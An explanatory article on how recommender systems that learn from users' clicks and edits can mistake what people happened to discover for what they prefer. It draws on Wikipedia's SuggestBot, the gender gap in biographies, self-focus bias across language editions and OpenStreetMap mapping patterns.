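# How recommenders that learn from behaviour inherit their users' discovery biases

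## Recommenders that learn from behaviour, and the Wikipedia example

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Shops use recommenders to order their products, video and music services to fill the home screen, and news sites to choose the next headline. On Wikipedia, recommenders suggest articles that an editor might improve. Most of these systems work from a record of what each person did before, on the assumption that past actions reveal taste. This assumption is good enough to be useful, but people can only act on items they have discovered, meaning come across by any route. Discovery depends on friends, searches, links, the news and the recommender itself. A system that works only from the record can therefore treat an item someone has never discovered as one that doesn't interest them.

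### Behavioural data and ratings

Behavioural data are records of what users do, such as edits, clicks, plays and purchases. Researchers mostly call them "implicit feedback", in contrast to "explicit feedback", where users say what they like through star ratings or a thumbs up or down.

Behavioural data is attractive mainly because there is so much of it. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that ratings are a clear signal but scarce, because most users do not regularly take the extra step of rating anything, whereas ordinary use of a site produces behavioural data continuously. Wikipedia is an extreme case because it does not ask its editors to rate the articles they might work on next, but it keeps a public record of their edits.

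Ratings may also measure the wrong thing. Netflix replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs up or down in 2017. Todd Yellin, then its vice-president of product, described a large gap between how people rated titles and what they watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). His example was a viewer who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. Netflix also said in its announcement, *goodbye stars hello thumbs*, that many members had misunderstood the stars. They knew star ratings from shops and review apps, where a rating feeds a public average, and did not realise that Netflix used theirs to personalise their suggestions. Netflix based the percentage "match" it showed beside each title solely on the viewer's habits and behaviour.

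Behavioural data can be misleading. A click may be accidental, and a purchase may be a gift. Ratings are noisy too, because people rate inconsistently as their attention, motivation and circumstances change, but *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) judges behaviour to be arguably noisier. Some users also click, skip or linger deliberately to steer their feeds, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) argues that this blurs the line between explicit and implicit feedback.

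The most serious fault of behavioural data here is that they contain almost no evidence of dislike. A play or an edit usually counts as a sign of liking, but the absence of one is ambiguous, since the user may have seen the item and passed it over or may never have come across it. Ratings would not fully solve this, because people rate only what they have found, but a one-star rating at least shows that the user found the item and disliked it.

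### From a history to a list of suggestions

Suppose a Wikipedia editor has worked on the articles about the cello and about the violin maker Antonio Stradivari. A recommender can use those two articles in several ways to choose a third to suggest.

One is to compare text. The software turns each article into a row of numbers that summarises its wording, then looks for other articles with similar numbers. The article on the viola would be a likely result. In *Growing Wikipedia Across Languages via Recommendation*, Wulczyn, West and colleagues built a system of this kind to suggest articles that existed in English but were missing in French. They used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts the vocabulary of a large collection into recurring themes, to score every article on 400 topics. They then averaged the scores of the articles an editor had recently worked on. They called this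 average the editor's interest vector, and treated missing articles with scores closer to it as better suggestions.

To test the idea, they took 100,000 editors of English Wikipedia, hid the article each had edited most recently, and ranked all the articles by distance from the interest vector that the earlier edits produced. A history of sixteen articles worked best, and longer ones did slightly worse. The harmonic mean of the hidden articles' ranks was 192 among some five million. This kind of average gives great weight to the best ranks, so many of the hidden articles will have ranked much lower. Editors evidently stay within topics, but this test can't show whether they do so out of taste or because one article on a subject leads them to the next.

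Another way to find candidates is to follow links. The article on Stradivari links to Cremona, the town where he worked, so Cremona becomes a candidate. It is a stronger candidate if other articles in the editor's history also link to it.

Collaborative filtering ignores the content of the items. It finds users whose histories overlap with a given user's and recommends other items from those histories. If many of the people who edited the articles on the cello and Stradivari also edited one about a concert hall in Vienna, it recommends the concert hall article, even though neither the article's text nor its links connect it to violins. The method needs only behavioural data, which helps explain why it underlies most recommender systems.

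It also tends towards popularity bias, favouring items that already have many recorded interactions. An item with few recorded users seldom appears in an overlapping history, however well it might suit the person. Exposure, meaning that the platform has shown an item to a user, is only one route to discovery. Once a recommender is running, it supplies part of that exposure. This creates a feedback loop in which people act on what the recommender shows them, the system trains on those actions, and the next recommendations follow from the new record.

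### SuggestBot

In 2007, Dan Cosley and three colleagues introduced SuggestBot, a program that matches Wikipedia editors with articles that need work, a job researchers call task routing. It combined text comparison, link following and collaborative filtering. The program was still running in 2022, and *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms* (Houtti, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes how the later version works.

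Editors can request a single set of suggestions or subscribe to regular ones, for instance every two weeks. SuggestBot reads the editor's past edits, and each of its three algorithms produces a list of more than a thousand articles, ranked by relevance, the program's estimate of how well an article fits the editor. SuggestBot then cycles through the three lists, each time taking the highest-ranked remaining article that passes its filters, until it has 30 articles.

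The filters strongly affect which articles SuggestBot suggests. One removes articles that it has recently suggested to the same editor. Another selects articles by the kind of work they need. Wikipedia's editors tag articles by hand as, for example, lacking sources, needing cleanup or expansion, or being an "orphan" that few other articles link to. SuggestBot reserves places in the set for each kind of task, and six of the 30 places always go to articles that lack sources. Relatively few candidates have the right tag, so the program discards 461 on average before it finds a suitable one, and even ordinary suggestions tend to come from well down the ranking.

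SuggestBot posts the finished set on the editor's Talk page, which is the account's public message board. The editor sees each article's title, daily views and quality, along with the task. Houtti and colleagues reproduce one such set, which mixes squash players, electric guitar makers and European political institutions. About half of its entries came from an experiment the researchers ran on SuggestBot in late 2022, although the set looks like the profile of one person with three interests.

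### How well edit history predicts editing

In the original evaluation, these personalised suggestions led to about four times as much editing as articles picked at random. This result is the strongest reason for Wikipedia recommenders to learn from past behaviour, and anyone who wants them to rely on it less has to take the result into account.

Wulczyn and colleagues later ran a larger test of the same principle. In June 2015 they emailed about 12,000 editors of French Wikipedia who also knew English, and suggested five missing articles to each. They randomly assigned each editor to receive either articles close to the editor's interest vector or articles drawn at random. They compared the suggested articles with a further 100,000 missing articles that they suggested to nobody, to see how many would have been written anyway.

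| | Personalised | Random | Not suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors contacted | 6,011 | 6,029 | – |
| Editors who started a suggested article | 4.3% | 2.4% | – |
| Editors who published one | 2.3% | 1.1% | – |
| Articles created within a month | 1.05% | 0.59% | 0.32% |

Personalisation roughly doubled the response, whereas SuggestBot's increase was fourfold. The gap is plausibly smaller here because both groups' suggestions came from the same ranking of the 300,000 missing articles most likely to find readers, so even the random suggestions were selected for likely readership. Writing a new article is also a bigger job than repairing an old one, even with the translation tool that the email linked to. Comparison with the bottom row of the table shows that articles suggested to editors at random were still almost twice as likely to be created as articles suggested to no one. Part of this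 may be the effect of receiving any reminder to contribute, but some editors were evidently willing to write about subjects outside their editing history when someone suggested them.

The four-fold gain is relative to a low baseline. Uptake, the share of suggested articles that users act on, was 2.0% for SuggestBot in the last four months of 2021, counting any edit within 30 days. For every article an editor took up, about 49 drew no response, and most of those non-responses carry little information about editors' tastes.

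Personalisation also has a practical argument in its favour. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid and can stop whenever they like. Warncke-Wang and colleagues warned in 2015 against "simplistic attempts" to push them towards work that does not interest them, since they might edit less or leave. Houtti and colleagues accept that there is good reason for caution. Neither evaluation establishes why an editor's history predicts their editing. Personalised suggestions differ from random ones both in how well they suit the editor's taste and in how familiar the subject is, and either difference could produce a higher response.

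### Content gaps

The distinction matters on Wikipedia because it is a shared resource, and its readers miss out on whatever its editors have not covered. A content gap is a subject that such a resource covers less, or less well, than others of comparable importance. Houtti and colleagues attribute much of Wikipedia's content gaps to self-focus bias, contributors' tendency to write about what is familiar and important to them.

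The gap that people count most often is in biographies. In October 2014, women were the subject of 15.53% of the biographies on English Wikipedia. The share reached 19.5% by April 2023 and passed 20% in December 2024. The latest count, from WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write missing articles about women, is 20.38% on 20 June 2026, or 435,186 of 2,135,812 biographies. Women accounted for about 28% of the net growth in biographies during 2025, but their overall share rose by only a quarter of a percentage point because there were already two million biographies.

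The headline figure depends on which occupations Wikipedia covers as well as on how it treats women within them. Andrew Gray's analysis of living people, published in August 2023, shows how much sport contributes. Among subjects born in the 1990s, 24.5% were women, but excluding athletes raised the share to 50.5%. Among those born in the 1950s, excluding athletes raised it only from 21.1% to 24.7%. The imbalance among younger subjects is therefore largely due to the number of articles about male athletes, while among older subjects it is also present in other occupations.

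Counting articles also doesn't show how easily people can find them. Women appear less often in articles other than their own biographies, such as those about institutions or mentors, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*. A reader who follows links from a random article is much less likely to reach an article about a woman artist than one about a male artist. Editors browse through the same links, and some recommenders follow them from articles an editor has already worked on. Both are therefore less likely to reach an article that few other articles link to, regardless of how much it would interest editors.

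Houtti and colleagues point out that an editor's history, which SuggestBot uses as input, reflects which articles the editor found as well as which ones the editor likes to work on. If a recommender treats the whole history as evidence of preference, a skew in the articles the editor came across can narrow its suggestions, even if the editor's interests are broader.

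## Separating what users choose from what they happened to find

An edit, click or purchase enters the record only after two things have happened. The person came across the item, and then chose to act on it. In symbols:

P(action) = P(discovered) × P(chosen | discovered)

The last term is the probability that someone chooses an item, given that they have discovered it. We can estimate the left-hand side from a log of actions, but the log contains neither factor on the right. An editor who has worked on 18% of the articles in a category may have found all of them and edited 18%, found only 18% and edited every one, or done something in between. A longer log measures the 18% more precisely but doesn't narrow that range.

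Research on recommenders uses several versions of the formula. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) introduced a model that estimates whether a user has come across an item separately from whether the user decided to click on it. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) writes the probability of a click as the probability of exposure times relevance, and points out that only the click is observable. Research on web search, such as *Identifiability Matters* (2023), uses the same product because people click only on results they have looked at. The first factor in this work is usually exposure, which is narrower than discovery.

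Asking people to compare items has the same limit as asking them to rate items. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) warns that rankings can also end up "conflating exposure with taste".

University libraries often treat an unused ebook as an unwanted one and may decline to renew it, a problem Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias (2026) examine in *Retrievable but Unencountered*. At Hacettepe University in Turkey, readers had access to 35,624 ebooks before the library decided which to buy, and they used 2,462. The lack of recorded use for any of the other 33,162 is evidence of preference only if a reader noticed the title and passed it over. The title may instead have never appeared on anyone's screen, appeared without anyone noticing it, or been read through a channel that the statistics do not cover.

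Differences in what people notice can be large. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias cite a study of about 21,000 printed books in which those at eye level were used inside the library about 2.3 times as much as those on the bottom shelf. Libraries generally shelve by subject, not merit, so much of the difference presumably comes from what browsers saw.

### Two editors with the same log

Suppose Wikipedia has 100 biographies of men and 100 of women in some field, and two editors work on them.

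| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Men's biographies found | 90 | 50 |
| Women's biographies found | 10 | 50 |
| Share edited of the men's biographies found | 20% | 36% |
| Share edited of the women's biographies found | 20% | 4% |
| Men's biographies edited | 18 | 18 |
| Women's biographies edited | 2 | 2 |

Suppose Editor A comes across 90 articles about men and 10 about women, and edits one in five of each. Editor B comes across equal numbers of each but is nine times as likely to edit an article about a man. Each edits 18 articles about men and 2 about women. A recommender that learns only from these edits will treat both editors as preferring articles about men, although A has no such preference.

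Suppose the recommender now sends A and B 20 new biographies each, 18 of men and two of women, to match their record. At the rates in the table, B would edit six or seven, nearly all about men, and A would edit four. Because A edits the same share of everything, about 90% of A's new edits would also be about men, and the system would seem to have guessed correctly. If each list held ten men and ten women, both editors would edit four articles, and two of A's would be about women. Skewing the list therefore doesn't increase A's edits, but balancing everyone's list would reduce B's by more than a third. This gives whoever runs the recommender a practical reason to find out which kind of editor each user is.

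Many other editors could have left the same log. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) argue in *Revealed Attentional Interference* that, without some restriction on attention, any pattern of choices is compatible with any preferences. They imagine a person who considers only one option at a time, and who considers each option exactly as often as the data show them choosing it. Preferences then make no difference, because the person never has two options to compare. Even someone who would always rather write about women could in principle leave a log of 18 men and two women. Such a person is unlikely, but ruling them out requires an assumption about attention or further evidence.

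Two explanations that fit the data equally well can still lead to different decisions. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) models shoppers who either buy a product or do without. They all have the same preferences, but each ignores anything above a personal price limit. This model can reproduce any choice data that comes from a standard economic model in which shoppers notice everything and differ in taste. But the two models give different estimates of the harm from a price rise. If a shopper who notices everything stops buying when the price passes $10, the product was worth about $10 to them and they lose little. A shopper in Patel's model may stop buying at the same price even though the product is worth $15 to them, so the standard model underestimates the loss.

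### The editor who watched the World Cup

Houtti and colleagues illustrate the error with an imaginary editor who loves working on biographies. While watching the final of the 2022 men's football World Cup, he looks up each player on Wikipedia and edits many of their articles. A recommender might then offer him other articles about sport, or more biographies of men, although he would happily work on any biography he came across. Real readers also often go to Wikipedia to learn about current events, and their attention moves across clusters of linked articles as a story develops, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025).

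The editor found no biographies of women that evening, so we don't know how often he would have chosen to edit one. If he had found fifty and edited none, that would be fairly good evidence that they didn't interest him, but a system that stores only edits would have the same record in both cases. His edits are also consistent with at least three tastes, for football, for the lives of men and for biography in general, and each would call for a different next suggestion.

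Users sometimes notice when suggestions become too narrow. Houtti and colleagues point to someone who asked on SuggestBot's discussion page whether there was a way to increase its "temperature", a technical term for the randomness of a program's output.

### Seeking something out and accepting it when shown

The World Cup example is convenient because the fixture list determined which articles the editor looked up. People more often find things because they went looking for them. Someone who spends a weekend reading about naval history comes across naval articles because the subject interests them, and even the football fan chose to watch the match. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) cites work in which some economists model the options a person considers as the result of a search that takes effort. If people search where they expect to find something they want,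 what they find is already evidence of their taste. Part of Editor A's 90-to-10 skew could be real preference that took effect before A opened any article, and a recommender that corrected for the whole skew would discard useful information.

This objection also limits what anyone can infer from a complete list of A's discoveries. The formula at the start of this section always holds, but P(chosen | discovered) describes only the items that the person found. To predict what the person would do with the rest, the usual click model assumes that, among items with the same recorded features, those the person saw are no more relevant than those they did not see. *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020) makes this assumption explicit and describes it as rarely true in practice.

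Editor A shows how much the assumption matters. A found ten biographies of women and edited two. Applying that 20% rate to the 90 that A has not found predicts 18 more edits. But if A found the first ten through an interest in jazz, and few of the others are about musicians, A might edit only 5% of the others, or four or five articles.

The objection is right that searching reveals preference, but it reveals only what people seek out. A recommender also needs data on what they would accept if shown it. People can accept a suggestion without making the effort to search or thinking of the item themselves. Some editors of French Wikipedia accepted even the random suggestions from Wulczyn and colleagues.

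Wikipedia's lists of priority articles suggest why users' choices can differ from what they happened to find. Houtti, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *We Need a Woman in Music*, studied the discussions behind Vital Articles, a project in which volunteers list the subjects that most deserve a first-rate article. Participants repeatedly argued for a better balance between men and women and between regions of the world, and one would have put Édith Piaf ahead of Michael Jackson for this reason. Yet only 16.5% of the biographies on the lists were of women, compared with 18.5% on English Wikipedia as a whole at the time. On the third of the project's five levels, which brings the list to 1,000 articles, the figure was 8.9%. Of the participants who stated their gender, 7.1% were women.

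A participant in a similar project was surprised that its list had no article on menstruation, but admitted that, as a man, "I wouldn't have even thought to add it". This shows that people can fail to look for something they would welcome. The evidence is indirect, because the volunteers were judging which articles matter to an encyclopedia, not which ones they would like to edit. Those who argued for balance may also not be the people who proposed most of the entries.

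### Tastes that people have not yet discovered

So far the argument has assumed that Editor A has a settled taste, which the right evidence would reveal. People may not know what they like until they have tried it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who has to work out their own preferences from experience. Each good has a fixed value to the consumer, who does not know what it is. After consuming a bundle of goods, the consumer feels an overall level of satisfaction:

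u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₙβₙ + ε

Here x₁ is the amount of the first good in the bundle, β₁ is its true value to the consumer, α is a known baseline and ε is random noise, such as a bad mood. The consumer estimates the true values from all past bundles using least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. If a new experience is better or worse than expected, the consumer revises the estimates.

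Satisfaction comes from the whole bundle, so someone who has always had two goods together can learn what the pair is worth but not how much each contributes. Suppose a person has had two goods together nine times and each of them alone once. In this model, having them together a tenth time reduces the total expected squared error of their estimates of the two goods' values by only about half a percent, because it mostly repeats what they already knew. Having one of the goods alone instead reduces it by about 31%.

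Della Lena and colleagues also allow a bundle to be a single product with several attributes. The World Cup editor's articles fit this description, since each combines biography, football and a male subject. After editing twenty of them, he may know that he enjoys such articles without knowing which attribute he enjoys. He would learn very little from editing another footballer's biography. He would learn more from editing a biography of a woman scientist, because it has neither of the other two attributes.

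Their general result concerns a designer who chooses a person's experiences without knowing that person's tastes. The surest way to slow the person's learning is to keep offering the goods they have most often had together, which the authors identify with popularity bias. The most effective single step to speed up learning is to offer a combination that breaks up the familiar pairings. In theory this can mean offering a negative amount of some goods, so a real recommender would have to approximate it, for instance by giving more weight to items that have rarely appeared alongside the usual ones. Over a long period, offering every good by itself and equally often gives the lowest possible error. If the designer permanently drops some goods from the bundles, the person never finishes learning what those goods are worth.

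Experiencing several goods together can also mislead a consumer. If the bundle is better than expected because of a good they underrated, they may give part of the credit to another good that they already overrated.

The model is theoretical and assumes an unusually careful consumer who remembers every experience and weighs them all as a statistician would. It also assumes that true tastes stay constant, so it leaves out people who grow fonder of whatever they know well. Even so, it complicates the idea of what a person would accept if shown it, because a first response to an unfamiliar subject reflects the person's current guess about whether they will like it, and that guess may rest on very little evidence. An editor who ignores one suggested biography of a chemist might come to enjoy such articles after working on three.

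### Information that could tell the two editors apart

Econometricians have worked on the same problem since at least 1977, when Manski's general model of choice allowed for the researcher not knowing which options each person chose from. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) explains that later work has usually separated preference from consideration by restricting one of them or by relying on particular kinds of variation in the data. Someone who runs a recommender therefore has to either make an assumption about how people find things or collect more than a list of their actions.

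The most obvious addition is a record of what each person saw. Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias propose that libraries log each time a title appears in a list of results or a display, then match these appearances to later requests. A similar log on Wikipedia might show that Editor A had come across only ten biographies of women, but it would miss whatever A discovered elsewhere. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommenders, found that logged exposure accounted for only some of the clicks.

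A display log also shows what was on the screen, not what the person noticed. Cheung and colleagues show that combining display records with choices can at least put an upper limit on how often people noticed an item. Suppose a music service displays a listener's favourite song in 80% of sessions, and the listener would pick it whenever they noticed it. If they pick it in 8% of sessions, they noticed it in at most a tenth of the sessions that displayed it. The calculation depends on knowing that the song is the favourite, which is usually what the service is trying to find out.

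Users' preferences are easier to separate from what they happened to find if the same item appears in different circumstances. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies models that explain a click on a search result by adding a score for its position on the page to a score for its relevance. If one document always appears first and another always appears second, the model can raise the score for first place and lower the first document's score by the same amount without changing any of its predictions. If the first document sometimes appears second, the change in its clicks measures the effect of position. Not every document has to move, as long as those that do connect all the positions, directly or through other positions. In the paper's simulations, a model with a separate score for each document could not recover the effect of position from a ranking that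 never changed, but it succeeded once some users received a random order.

Documents that stay in place can also provide the evidence if similar documents appear at different positions. Fewer documents will count as similar, though, if the model uses more features to describe them. An auditor of Wikipedia could similarly look for comparable articles that editors reached by different routes.

Changes in the options on offer can serve the same purpose. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* proves that choice frequencies and data on how often each menu of options was available in different markets are enough to separate choice from how people came to face each menu. It also cites research that used institutional changes to work out which hospitals patients had considered.

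Patel lists three further sources of evidence that economists use. One is surveys of which brands people know. Researchers could similarly ask Editor A which of the 200 biographies looked familiar. Another is a factor that affects either attention or preference but not both. Wikipedia's Main Page, which received about 15 million visits a day in 2022, could provide one. It features a summary of one article each day, which makes many more editors aware of the article without making its subject more appealing to them. The test would be imperfect because featured articles are already among the best on the site and need little editing.

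The third source is a randomised experiment. In an ordinary recommender log, the system's earlier estimate of an item's appeal affects whether, where and to whom the item appears, so a high click rate partly reflects that estimate. Random assignment removes this influence. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) gives the example of tests at the news site Upworthy that kept the article and picture the same and assigned headlines at random, so any difference in clicks was due to the wording.

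The equivalent for the two editors would be to send each of them 50 biographies of women that they had not seen. At the rates in the table, A would edit ten and B would edit two. Real response rates are much lower. At SuggestBot's 2.0% uptake, each would edit about one, too few to tell the editors apart. An experiment on Wikipedia therefore has to pool the responses of many editors, and the average will not show which of them resemble A and which resemble B.

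## Measuring self-focus bias, the skew that contributors bring

Pooling the responses of many editors does not remove a skew they all share. People who write for the same encyclopedia often have a language, a country and an education in common, so they tend to come across the same subjects and miss the same ones. A recommender that learns from their edits, or from the links between their articles, inherits this skew before it has recommended anything. Its operator can measure much of the skew in advance, without an experiment.

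*Measuring Self-Focus Bias in Community-Maintained Knowledge Repositories* (Hecht and Gergle, 2009) proposed a way to measure self-focus bias, which it defined as occurring when contributors record information that is important and correct to them and to many others in their community, but not to the contributors of similar collections. Detecting it therefore requires comparing collections. A long article on water, for example, is not a sign of self-focus, because every encyclopedia has one. Wikipedia suits this comparison because volunteers write a separate edition in each language, and all editions aim to cover the world's knowledge.

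### Counting the links to each country

Hecht and Gergle looked at links between articles as well as at which articles existed. If an editor of French Wikipedia links the article on the Second World War to the one on Juno Beach, where Canadian troops landed on D-Day, the link shows that the editor thinks the beach matters to the war. An article with many incoming links is therefore one that contributors consider relevant to many other subjects.

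They took copies of 15 language editions from autumn 2008, with 8.9 million articles and 217 million links between them. Many articles about places include coordinates, which allowed the researchers to assign each one to a country. For each edition, they then added up the links pointing to all the articles in each country. If an edition had only two articles about places in the United States, with seven incoming links each, the American total would be 14. The self-focus ratio compares two of these totals:

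self-focus ratio = (highest total for a country where many people speak the edition's language) ÷ (highest total for any other country)

In the English edition, the United States had the most links, 1,366,261. The United Kingdom came second, but it is also English-speaking, so the comparison is with France, which came third with 189,698. The ratio is 1,366,261 / 189,698 = 7.2.

| Edition | Top home country | Top other country | Self-focus ratio |
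|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States: 1,366,261 | France: 189,698 | 7.2 |
| Japanese | Japan: 453,048 | Italy: 70,922 | 6.4 |
| French | France: 489,999 | Italy: 116,544 | 4.2 |
| Finnish | Finland: 55,331 | United States: 25,664 | 2.2 |

A ratio above 1 means that the edition has more links to a home country than to any other country. Twelve of the 15 editions had ratios above 1. In the Finnish edition, Finland received more than twice as many links as the United States, even though it had only about five million people. No country in sub-Saharan Africa received a substantial number of links in any edition.

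The exceptions were Dutch (0.7), Swedish (0.6) and Portuguese (0.3). In the Dutch and Swedish editions, the United States came first and the home country second. Hecht and Gergle suggest that contributors in these two highly bilingual societies may have drawn more on English Wikipedia, or may have been more "interested and/or aware" of American places. Link totals cannot distinguish interest from awareness. In the Portuguese edition, both Italy and the United States came ahead of Brazil. Hecht and Gergle had no firm explanation, but thought a bot (an automated editing program) might be responsible.

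### How far to trust the ratio

The ratio does not adjust for population. The United States had roughly five times as many people as France in 2008. Per thousand residents, the English edition had about 4.5 links to American places and 3 to French ones, so the ratio falls from 7.2 to about 1.5.

Comparing editions avoids this problem. The United States had 7.2 times as many links as France in the English edition, but about a sixth as many in the French edition. The ratio therefore differs by a factor of about 44 between the editions, and the countries' populations cannot explain this because they are the same in both cases. This comparison is also closer to Hecht and Gergle's definition, which depends on what the contributors to similar collections consider important.

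Across all 15 editions, the average correlation between two editions' country totals was only 0.365, where 1 would mean that both divided their links among countries in the same proportions. The average correlation between the totals and population was even lower, at 0.183. The Catalan and Spanish editions were the most alike, at 0.950. Many people speak both languages, so contributors may have translated articles from one edition to the other, but they may also share interests.

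Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which articles exist. When Hecht and Gergle counted only places that had an article in all 15 languages, the correlations rose considerably but stayed far below 1. The village of Chicken, Alaska, had an article in only four of the editions. Once someone creates such an article, other editors usually link it to the nearest road. It will almost certainly also link to the articles on Alaska and the United States, which raises the American total. A recommender like SuggestBot, which suggests improvements to existing articles, can't suggest the missing ones.

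As a check, Hecht and Gergle replaced the simple count with PageRank, an algorithm from web search that gives more weight to links from pages that receive many links. The calculation was so demanding that they ran it only on the three smallest editions. The ratio fell from 2.9 to 2.7 for Catalan, from 2.2 to 1.7 for Finnish and from 1.4 to 0.5 for Norwegian. They describe the patterns as similarly strong, but the Norwegian edition no longer favours its home country on this measure, possibly because its self-focus comes mainly from links in minor articles.

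Bots also affect the totals. One added links from many American towns to their counties, although Hecht and Gergle think people would have made most of these links anyway. Italy's high totals are harder to explain, but they would be consistent with automated work on Italian places in several languages. Italy was the top foreign country in the Japanese and French editions and came ahead of Brazil in the Portuguese one. Without Italy, the Japanese ratio would rise from 6.4 to 7.5 and the French from 4.2 to 6.1.

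The figures also date from 2008, when English Wikipedia had 2.6 million articles. It had more than six million by 2020, so 7.2 is not a current estimate. The ratio describes a whole community, so a high value does not show that any particular editor prefers subjects close to home. The ratio is also based on links, whereas many recommenders learn from edits.

Villamil Carrillo and Gandica (2026), in *Temporal patterns of preferences through Wikipedia editing in different languages*, use edits instead. They compare how eleven language editions divided their edits among 13 broad subjects, such as history and sport, and treat the numbers as evidence of each community's "genuine preferences". They use only data from Wikipedia's first decade because the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, later began encouraging editors to fill gaps in coverage. This avoids that influence, but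 the edits still depend on both which topics editors had come across and which of those they chose to write about.

There is no neutral standard for how much attention each country should receive. Readers of Finnish Wikipedia may well need more information about Finland than readers elsewhere do. Similarly, the Vital Articles project's list of the top 1,000 articles on English Wikipedia included only three languages from outside the Indo-European family, and an editor on the project thought that Chinese or Arabic Wikipedia would rightly choose differently. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate a skew, but it does not show how much of the skew to correct.

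Later authors often use the term more loosely. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) summarises the 2009 result as language editions giving disproportionate coverage to their own geography, and notes that Miquel-Ribé and Laniado extended this kind of comparison to 40 languages in 2018. In their 2022 study of Vital Articles, Houtti and colleagues describe self-focus as editors mostly contributing content that relates to themselves. The looser meaning is useful for studying gender, because there is no separate Wikipedia written by women to compare with the existing one. But researchers then need another standard, such as the editors' own aims, differences between male and female contributors, or an outside list of notable people.

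### Editors who want balance and produce unbalanced lists

Vital Articles participants state their aims publicly. They maintain five lists of increasing length, from 10 articles to 50,000, and change them only after a discussion reaches consensus. Houtti and colleagues identified 794 participants, who had made a median of 6,419 edits, compared with two for all registered accounts. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to explain what they leave out.

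The researchers sorted 300 statements from the discussions by the reasons editors gave. Some reasons concerned a subject's importance, for example to history or everyday life. Others concerned the list as a whole, including its balance. One editor suggested that if sport were added to the list, an activity dominated by women, perhaps dance, should be added too. Another supported including the Zulu leader Shaka so that coverage would not be entirely Western. The researchers found the same set of reasons in a further 100 statements from a similar project for all language editions.

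To see whether other methods would include more women, Houtti and colleagues compared the editors' lists with the top 50,000 articles from each of three automatic rankings. Women were the subjects of 32% of the biographies in the ranking by page views, 16.5% on the editors' lists and 9.6% in the ranking by PageRank. The share in the ranking by number of edits was above the sitewide figure of 18.5%.

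The researchers also projected what would happen if editors spent five years bringing articles up to "featured" status, Wikipedia's highest standard, in the order of each ranking. Following the editors' lists would reduce women's share of featured biographies from 15.4% to 14.7%. Ordering articles by past edits would increase it to 16.4%, and ordering them by page views, to 21.4%. These projections assume that editors follow the order perfectly, which volunteers would not do.

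A recommender trained on past editing would not necessarily favour men more than Wikipedia already does. Heavily edited biographies include a higher proportion of women than biographies in general, so a preference for such articles would not by itself lower women's share. Recommendations based on links are more likely to pass the skew on, judging by the PageRank figure.

Houtti and colleagues point to the nomination process to explain why editors who value balance produce lists like these. Someone has to write a reasonably persuasive proposal before an article can join a list, and editors are more likely to make the effort for subjects they already follow. A person may want more women on the list of composers without being able to name any who are missing. The editor who had not thought of menstruation was in a similar position.

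One participant said that the 1,000-article list had fewer than 150 people on it. At 8.9% women, that is about 13 women at most, and replacing about 14 men with women would raise the share to the sitewide average. A shortage of nominations could easily explain a gap this small. If aversion were the main cause, nominations of women should fail more often than equally strong nominations of men, which someone could check in the public discussions.

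Other explanations are possible. Participants look for subjects of lasting significance, and women have had less access to power through most of history, so fewer women may meet the criterion as editors apply it. Editors can also support balance in a discussion without giving anything up, and some may value it less when it means removing someone they admire. Few participants are women, but this alone doesn't show whether the men overlook women or rate them as less important.

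The results for geography are evidence against a simple link between who the editors are and what they choose. English Wikipedia's editors live mostly in the Global North, Wikimedia's term for developed countries. Yet among articles tied to one part of the world, the editors' lists gave the Global South a larger share than any of the three automatic rankings did. Houtti and colleagues suggest that over the centuries power has shifted more between regions than between men and women, so a test of lasting significance would favour places such as Egypt. Missing regions may also be easier to notice than missing women, because anyone can compare a list with a map, and there is no equally familiar guide to the women a list has left out.

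### Who maps what on OpenStreetMap

Researchers can compare contributors directly on OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers draw and label. In *The Gendered Geography of Contributions to OpenStreetMap*, Das, Hecht and Gergle (2019) studied edits to the map of the United States, excluding large automated imports. They tried to identify the gender of the 2,000 most active editors from their names, profiles and social media accounts. They succeeded for 1,105 people, of whom 57 were women.

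Men and women mapped different places. Men had edited in all 3,109 counties of the contiguous United States, and women in 1,017. The larger number of men does not explain this gap, because the 57 most active men alone had covered 3,107. Das and colleagues also compared the most rural quarter of counties with the most urban quarter. Within these two groups, 7.4% of men's edits were in the rural counties, compared with 1.9% of women's.

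Drawing on earlier work in feminist geography, the researchers classed childcare centres, kindergartens and nursing homes as feminised spaces, and nightclubs, strip clubs and barber shops as masculinised ones. Feminised spaces received 86% of the men's edits to places in either class and 68% of the women's, the opposite of the pattern that simple self-focus would produce.

This result is suggestive, but the women's figure is based on only 88 edits. When the researchers analysed the data by editor, so that a few very active people could not dominate, the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The categories are also crude, since a father may know the local kindergarten better than the local nightclub.

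Das and colleagues suggest that self-focus may be weaker on OpenStreetMap because mapping a place takes little knowledge. Someone walking past a kindergarten can add its name and location, but writing an encyclopedia article about it would take much more knowledge and effort. If so, Wikipedia editors might be more willing to leave their usual subjects to do small jobs, such as adding a source, than to write a new article.

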